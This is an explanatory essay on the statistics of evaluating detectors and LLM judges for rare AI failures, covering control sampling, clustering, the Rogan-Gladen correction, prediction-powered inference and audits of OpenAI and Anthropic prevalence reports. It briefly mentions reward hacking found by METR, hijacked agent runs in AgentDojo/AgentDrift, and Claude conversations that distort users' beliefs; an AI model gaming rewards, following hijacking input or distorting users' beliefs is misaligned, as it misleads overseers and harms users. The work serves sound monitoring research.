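Suppose a control takes five minutes to label and one in 25 conversations found by a keyword search is a real failure, so finding a positive takes 125 minutes. The best split then rises fivefold, from about 20 controls per positive to about 100. In 500 hours, labellers could label 4,800 controls and find 48 positives, enough to estimate s/f to within a factor of 1.37. With 20 controls per positive, they could label about 2,670 controls and find 133 positives in the same time, and the factor would be 1.47.

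Controls can take far less time if the builder reads only those the detector flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reading time averages about three seconds per control. Even if a positive took only five minutes, the formula would give about 200 controls per positive.

The builder must also divide the controls between hard cases and ordinary conversations. If the aim is an accurate overall false-positive rate, the best number of each type is proportional to

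w_k · √(f_k(1−f_k)),

where w_k is the type's share of real failure-free traffic and f_k is its false-positive rate. In the earlier illustration, hard cases made up 2% of traffic and the detector flagged 6.6% of them, along with 0.5% of everything else. Of 2,000 controls, about 134 should then be hard. But drawing the two types in their natural proportions, with only 40 hard controls, is nearly as good. The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points either way, compared with 0.22 for an even mix. The argument for including many more hard controls is that the builder wants to know the rate on hard cases for its own sake, and 40 of them would yield only two or three false positives.

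A different purpose can reverse the balance between controls and positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the best split when the labels serve to correct a judge's estimate of how common something is. For an accurate judge that flags a share p of cases, it is approximately

n0/n1 = (1/p − 1) · √(f/(1−s)).

If the judge flags half of all cases and has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 96%, this formula gives a recommended ratio of one control to two positives. For estimating precision with the same judge, the earlier formula gives 49 controls to one positive.

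### Why four controls per case is too few

Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that using more than about four controls per case adds little power. It applies to studies that test whether an exposure, such as smoking, is more common among people with a disease (cases) than among people without it (controls). Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that the rule assumes a fixed number of cases, a weak association and the usual 5% significance level.

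When the association is weak, exposure is about as common in cases as in controls, so a control contributes about as much information as a case. With J controls per case, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1 + 1/J. This factor is 2 with one control per case, 1.25 with four and 1.2 with five, and it never falls below 1. The fifth control therefore improves efficiency by only 4%. *Application of the matched nested case-control design* gives the same figure.

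In a detector test, a flag takes the place of the exposure, and it is far more common among positives than among controls. For the illustrative detector, (1−f)/f is 99 while (1−s)/s is 0.25. With 100 positives, extra controls have the following effect:

| Controls per positive | Expected false positives | s/f known within a factor of |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.56 |
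| 100 | 100 | 1.24 |
| No limit | – | 1.10 |

The first two rows are rough because they involve so few false positives. Still, stopping at four controls per positive would clearly waste much of the information in the positives. The controls remain the larger source of uncertainty until there are nearly 40,000 of them. A builder who has run out of positives, as METR did after finding 103 natural examples of reward hacking, can therefore still improve the precision estimate by adding many more controls.

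This is consistent with the epidemiologists' advice. Katki and colleagues list rare exposures and large odds ratios as well-known exceptions to the rule, and the illustrative detector has both, since it flags 1% of controls and has an odds ratio of 396. *Application of the matched nested case-control design* also says that more than four controls can help when fewer than 10% of controls are exposed.

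Katki and colleagues argue for using more controls mainly because genetic studies test so many variants that they require very strong evidence for each one. At a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million, a study with a 20% chance of detecting an association using one control per case would have a 65% chance using four and an 84% chance using 50. A test of a single detector seldom needs such a strict threshold.

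### Controls from the same user or template

All the calculations so far treat controls as independent. But someone who writes about grief in one conversation may well do so in the next, and a detector that misreads the first is then more likely to misread the second. If each user contributes m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's verdicts on two failure-free conversations from the same user, n controls provide about as much information as

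n / (1 + (m−1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 controls count for about 1,580. If the detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and the guaranteed precision would fall from 44.5% to about 30%.

A within-user correlation of 0.1 implies strong clustering when false flags are rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a user with one falsely flagged conversation would have about an 11% chance of a false flag on any other. With 300 users and this correlation, the equivalent number of independent controls can't exceed 3,000, even if each user supplies thousands of conversations, so recruiting more users is usually better than collecting more conversations from the same ones.

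Generating controls from templates can reduce the effective sample size much more. If a builder generates 3,000 controls from 30 templates and the correlation within a template is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 33 independent controls.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, but resampling can allow for it without a separate estimate. The builder draws users at random with replacement until the sample has as many users as the original set, keeps all the conversations of each user drawn, and recalculates the false-positive rate. After, say, 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If templates are the main source of similarity, the builder draws templates instead. Abbasi and colleagues used this method for AgentDojo, where many runs attempt the same task, resampling 117 groups of runs that shared a task and a setting rather than individual runs.

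Resampling works poorly when few users account for the false positives. If one user produced them all, about 37% of the resamples would leave that user out and give a rate of zero. If there were no false positives, every resample would give zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that both resampled intervals and normal intervals adjusted for clustering were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly allowed for the clusters performed well at every sample size they tried. They had generated the data from that model, though, so it might do worse on real data.

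When there are no false positives, a cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to users rather than conversations. If none of 300 users had a false alarm in their first ten conversations, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of similar users would. This bound doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between conversations from the same user.

### Weighting the test set instead of thinning it

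A test set with 20 controls per positive still has far too high a proportion of failures for precision to be calculated directly from the raw counts. The builder can correct this by weighting each positive by b/n1 and each control by (1−b)/n0, where b is the base rate, n1 is the number of positives and n0 is the number of controls. Precision is then the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all flagged conversations, which is equivalent to the precision formula.

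The builder can also calculate weights from the sampling itself, but only if the controls were drawn from a collection of known size. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* gives a medical example in which researchers keep all the patients with a disease but only 160 of the 400 without it. The test is positive for 30 of the patients with the disease and 40 of the 160 without it. Each of those 40 represents 2.5 patients (400/160), so the precision is 30/(30 + 2.5 × 40), or 23%, rather than the 43% obtained without weighting. This calculation doesn't require an assumed base rate.

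Another way to imitate a low base rate is to discard positives until they are rare enough, as an earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues did. The AgentDrift test data held 831 hijacked runs and 825 others, so imitating a 2% attack rate means keeping only about 17 hijacked runs at a time. For one detector, the resulting interval was 2.46 times as wide as the one from weighting all 831. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, discarding positives widened the interval about as much as losing five-sixths of the data would have.

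Individual controls and positives still have unequal influence on estimated precision after weighting. With 2,000 controls and 100 positives at a base rate of 0.1%, one flagged control carries about 50 times the weight of one flagged positive. If the detector flags 20 of the controls and 80 of the positives, estimated precision is 7.4%. It would rise to about 8.2% if a reviewer decided that two of the flagged controls were really failures and removed them from the controls. Dropping two mislabelled conversations from the flagged positives would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

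## Estimating how often failures occur from a detector's flags

A company that runs a failure detector on real traffic usually wants to know how common the failure is. The flag rate, the share of conversations that the detector flags, is the easiest figure to report, but it can be very different from the failure rate. The illustrative detector flags 1,079 of 100,000 conversations, or 1.08%, when only 0.1% contain the failure, so its flag rate is almost 11 times the failure rate.

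When a failure is common, the flag rate can instead underestimate how often it occurs. False alarms raise the flag rate and missed failures lower it. These errors cancel only when the failure rate equals f/(f + 1 − s), where s is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. For this detector, that is 4.8%. If 18% of conversations contained the failure, as in the earlier WildChat count, the detector would flag only 15.2%.

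### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flag rate q depends on the base rate b through the same formula that described contaminated controls:

q = b·s + (1−b)·f.

A builder who knows q, s and f can solve this for the base rate:

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the running example, (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) gives 0.1%, the correct figure. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test.

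*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommended it for language-model judges in November 2025, when many researchers were reporting a judge's raw verdicts as if they were true scores. The paper also gives a confidence interval. Suppose that the detector reads N conversations, and that the builder has measured f on n0 controls and s on n1 positives. The variance of the estimated base rate is then approximately

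[ q(1−q)/N + (1−b)²·f(1−f)/n0 + b²·s(1−s)/n1 ] / (s−f)².

The three terms represent chance variation in the flag rate, the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate. The published interval also adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which helps with small samples, and stays between 0% and 100%.

In simulations with a fairly poor judge (90% sensitivity and 70% specificity), 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did. However, the simulated rates rose from 0% in steps of five percentage points, so the simulations did not cover rates between 0% and 5%, where rare failures lie.

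### Why rare failures defeat the correction

When a failure is rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the running example, the flag rate and the false-positive rate differ by only 0.079 percentage points, so a small error in f can be larger than the difference. The next table shows how the number of controls used to measure f affects the estimated failure rate, assuming that the builder knows q and s exactly.

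| Controls | Standard error of f (points) | 95% margin on the failure rate (points) | Chance of a negative estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | ±0.78 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | ±0.25 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | ±0.078 | 0.6% |
| 158,000 | 0.025 | ±0.062 | under 0.1% |

The estimate is negative whenever the measured false-positive rate exceeds the flag rate. With 1,000 controls, the builder expects ten false positives, and an eleventh would make the estimated failure rate negative. Reducing the standard error of the false-positive rate to 0.025 percentage points would take about 158,000 controls. At five minutes each, labelling them would take about 13,000 hours, and the failure rate would still be uncertain by more than half its value.

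The published interval reflects all of this. If the detector flagged 10 of 1,000 controls and 80 of 100 positives, the interval for the running example would run from 0% to about 0.8%. That range correctly represents what the builder knows, but it includes both zero and eight times the true failure rate.

Even if the builder knew f exactly, the estimated failure rate would still be quite uncertain. The detector raises 999 false alarms on average in 100,000 conversations, but by chance the number could easily be 60 higher or lower, and the detector catches only 80 real failures. Adding this variation to the error from 158,000 controls widens the margin on the failure rate to about ±0.10 percentage points, and the interval just reaches zero. This part of the error is easy to reduce, because the builder can run the detector on more conversations without labelling them.

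The true-positive rate matters much less. Measuring s on 100 positives adds a standard error of only 0.005 points, because the variance formula multiplies the uncertainty in s by the square of the base rate. Nearly all the labels should therefore go to controls. The rule for dividing labels in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives about 20 controls per positive here, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 250. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the failure rate. That is reasonable when the judge is accurate and the outcome is common, but here the flag rate is almost 11 times the failure rate. Even so, with 10,000 labels, the rule's interval would be only about 2% wider than the best one.

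A difference in the false-positive rate between the controls and real use distorts the estimate more, and adding controls doesn't fix it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a wrong assumption about each rate biases a related estimate. For small errors, an error in f has (1−b)/b times the effect of an equal error in s. The same ratio holds for the Rogan-Gladen correction, so at a base rate of 0.1% an error in f has 999 times the effect. If the false-positive rate were 1.0% on the controls and 1.1% in real use, the estimated failure rate would be 0.23% instead of 0.1%. The false-positive rate roughly tripled for the two detectors of AI-written text when they moved from benchmark text to web pages. If it tripled to 3% here, the estimate would be 2.6%.

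### Comparing two models with the same correction

Companies often want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. One shortcut is to measure the detector's error rates once and use them for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. The paper describes each judge by Youden's index, s − f. The correction divides by this index, so it magnifies every error when the index is small.

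The index can vary a lot depending on which model is being evaluated. On biology questions, one judge had an index of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When one set of error rates was used for both models, the better model was estimated with high confidence to be worse. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap between the indices for the two models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

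Fiedler recommends checking the index, and how much it changes between models, before trusting a corrected estimate. For rare failures, this check isn't enough. The illustrative detector has a high index, 0.79, but a change of 0.001 in the index can still reverse a comparison. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, but its longer replies raise the detector's false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. A company that kept using the detector's old rates would estimate a failure rate of about 0.18% and conclude that the new model was worse.

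### A judge that reported no failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. Their company's AI agent takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scores the agent's test conversations, and an automatic gate passes or fails each one. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate did not fail any, but a person who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects and, counted separately, 7 recurring patterns that had not appeared in an earlier batch.

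The flag rate here was zero, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0 − f)/(s − f), which is zero or negative for any useful detector. The judge had often detected the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations in one set, but the gate did not use those notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so its true-positive rate for most of these defects was close to zero.

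A zero flag rate can put an upper limit on the failure rate if there is good evidence about s. If a detector known to catch 80% of failures flagged none of 100 conversations, the failure rate would probably be below about 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a limit like this requires human labels, and evidence about s does come from labelled failures. The company's gate had no such evidence.

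Zhang and colleagues also estimate how often failures would occur if a gate like theirs flagged 10% of conversations. Using a true-positive rate of about 20% and specificities from 95% to 100%, they get failure rates of 29% to 56%. They warn that these figures are only illustrative, because they never measured the specificity and because the 20% is the share of recurring patterns that the gate caught, whereas the formula requires the share of failing turns. A pattern that occurs in 50 turns might count as caught after one flag, although the true-positive rate per turn would be only 2%.

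### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a flag rate starts from a random sample of the same traffic. People label the sample, and the builder measures how far the detector's flag rate on it differs from the true failure rate. Subtracting that difference from the flag rate on the unlabelled conversations gives the estimate:

failure rate = flag rate on unlabelled conversations − (flag rate on labelled sample − failure rate in labelled sample).

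This method is called prediction-powered inference, and it doesn't require the builder to calculate s or f. Suppose people label 10,000 conversations and find ten failures, while the detector flags 108 of the same conversations. The detector's flag rate is then 0.98 percentage points higher than the labeled failure rate. Subtracting that difference from 1.079% gives an estimate of about 0.10%.

A refined version, PPI++, lets the builder decide how heavily to rely on the detector:

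failure rate = failure rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled conversations − flag rate on labelled sample).

The estimate is the same as ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ = 1 and doesn't use the detector's flags when λ = 0. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. It proves that in large samples, when the examples to label are chosen at random, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. For a judge with only 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about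 ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

The ranking was the same on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With a tenth of the votes as labels, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which barely narrows down the win rate.

Chen and colleagues simulated base rates from 10% to 90%. Their variance formulas also apply to the illustrative detector, but they give different results when failures are rare. The next table shows standard errors, in percentage points, when 10,000 randomly chosen conversations are labelled and the detector has been run on an unlimited number of others.

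| Method | Base rate 18% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count labelled failures, ignore the detector | 0.384 | 0.032 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.243 | 0.127 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.208 | 0.100 |
| PPI++ | 0.206 | 0.031 |

At a base rate of 18%, using the detector almost halves the standard error. At 0.1%, the first two corrections give estimates three to four times less precise than one that ignores the detector, because the number of false alarms in the sample varies much more than the number of failures. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.07, so it barely uses the detector and gains only 3%.

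*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly compares its correction with using human labels alone. None of the seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to do better, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The Rogan-Gladen correction still has one important advantage: it works with an enriched test set, while prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs labels from a random sample. On the balanced test of 1,000 failures and 1,000 controls, the detector flags 40.5% of conversations, while 50% contain the failure. Prediction-powered inference would add that 9.5-point difference to a flag rate of 1.079% and estimate a failure rate of 10.6%, which is more than 100 times too high.

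Shen and colleagues propose a third approach, which estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together while keeping the error rates within limits set by the labelled data. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A 30% reduction in squared error shrinks the typical error by about 16%, which is far too little to make an estimate useful if its margin of error is as large as the rate itself.

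### Labelling the flags

A two-stage audit uses the detector to decide which conversations people read. In the running example, reviewers might label 300 of the 1,079 flagged conversations, chosen at random. They would find about 22 failures, for a precision of 7.4% ± 3.0 points. Multiplying by 1,079 gives about 80 ± 32 detected failures. (The margin is really about ±27, since the reviewers have read more than a quarter of all the flags.)

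The audit takes 25 hours at five minutes per conversation, while reading the 158,000 controls would take about 13,000 hours. The audit is much faster because it counts the real failures among the flags directly instead of inferring their number from a small difference between two rates. Reading all 1,079 flagged conversations would take 90 hours and remove the sampling error.

Reviewers would still make mistakes. If they wrongly upheld 2% of the 999 false alarms, they would add about 20 false failures to the count of 80 real ones. They can also miss real failures. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

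The audit has so far counted only the 80 failures that the detector caught. Dividing by the detector's true-positive rate gives an estimated total of 80/0.8 = 100, if that rate is accurate for real traffic. But the rate usually comes from a test set, whose failures may be easier to catch. If the detector caught only 40% of real failures, the estimated total would be 80/0.4 = 200.

The alternative is to label a random sample of the unflagged conversations as well. Write v for the precision among flags and u for the share of unflagged conversations that contain the failure. The failure rate is then

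b = q·v + (1−q)·u.

In the example, 20 failures lie among 98,921 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 300 would contain none about 94% of the time, and the upper limit from the rule of three would then be about 990 missed failures. With 3,000 labels, the chance of finding none is still 54%, and the upper limit would be about 99. Reviewers would have to read half of all the unflagged conversations to expect to find ten of the 20. The Ash audit, in which clinicians also read both flagged and randomly chosen conversations, had the same problem because its random sample contained no known failures by the assistant.

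Still, when reviewers can label many conversations, a two-stage audit gives a more precise estimate than random labelling. With 10,000 labels, they could read all 1,079 flagged conversations and 8,921 unflagged ones. The standard error of the failure rate in these 100,000 conversations would be about 0.015 percentage points, half that of a simple random sample of the same size. This figure is rough because reviewers would expect to find fewer than two failures that the detector missed.

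If the detector gives scores, reviewers can sample more heavily just below the threshold and adjust for each conversation's chance of being selected. For example, if ten of the 20 missed failures were among the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, reading a random half of those conversations would find about five. This method does little to find failures that the detector scores as harmless, which may be the ones the builder most needs to learn about.

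### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also gives the figures cited earlier for psychosis and mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages) and for suicide risk (0.15% of weekly users). Some users fall into more than one group.

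OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. In a footnote, it adds that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the post OpenAI doesn't give the system's precision, true-positive rate or false-positive rate, or say whether the published percentages are raw flag rates or corrected estimates.

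If 0.01% of messages is a raw flag rate, the false-positive rate per message can't be much above 0.01%, since false alarms can't outnumber all flags. That is very low, but the true failure rate could still vary widely. If there were no false alarms and the detector caught 40% of failures, the true rate would be 0.025%. If the false-positive rate were 0.009% and the detector caught 80% of failures, the true rate would be about 0.00125%, a twentieth as much. Nothing in the post rules out either possibility.

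The rates per user are even harder to interpret. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.001% per message, so that only about a tenth of flagged messages are false alarms, and OpenAI counts a user after a single flag. If the errors were independent, about 0.05% of people who send 50 messages a week would be flagged by mistake, which is most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. Clustered errors would affect fewer users, but the post doesn't provide enough information to tell whether the errors are clustered.

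OpenAI reports only relative changes for bad replies in real traffic, as opposed to risky situations. For example, it reports a 65% drop in responses to suicide and self-harm conversations that fell short of its guidelines. Without the starting rate, a reader can't work out how often ChatGPT still fails. The accuracy of the 65% figure also depends on the detector's errors staying proportionally the same. If a fifth of the original flags were false alarms and the number of false alarms didn't change, the real drop would be 81%. If the new model's style affected how often the detector flagged its replies, the real drop could be larger or smaller than 65%.

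### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, leading them to hand over value judgements, or resulting in actions that don't reflect their values. The most common severe form was the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor rather than a form of disempowerment.

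The study mainly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. Even a perfect classifier would therefore show how often conversations are risky, not how often people are harmed. The researchers did find some cases of apparent harm, including users who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

According to the newsletter theslowai, the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Agreement is a form of accuracy, so it is a poor measure of false positives for something this rare. The false-positive rate can't be 5% on traffic where the classifier flags fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so the 95% must describe a different mix of cases or a different scale. A reader can't use it in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

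Differences between subjects may put an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Anthropic's summary puts severe potential at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. If these are raw flag rates and the classifier's false-positive rate is the same for every subject, the false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.01%, and at least 90% of the flags in the highest-rate subjects are correct. But the highest rates were in personal subjects such as relationships, where harmless conversations are also more likely to resemble harmful ones. The false-positive rate could well be higher there, so the limit from other subjects may not apply.

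Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback. They say the cause is uncertain, but mention changes in who gives feedback and in how much people trust AI. Another possible cause is a shift in the classifier's error rates, since Claude changed during that period.

For either company, labelling a few hundred randomly chosen flags would resolve much of this uncertainty. If reviewers upheld 240 of 300, precision would be between about 75% and 84%, and false alarms would account for at most a quarter of the reported rate. Privacy makes this harder, since Sharma and colleagues viewed no user's data without permission, and users who give permission may differ from those who don't. Even with these labels, the number of missed cases would remain uncertain.
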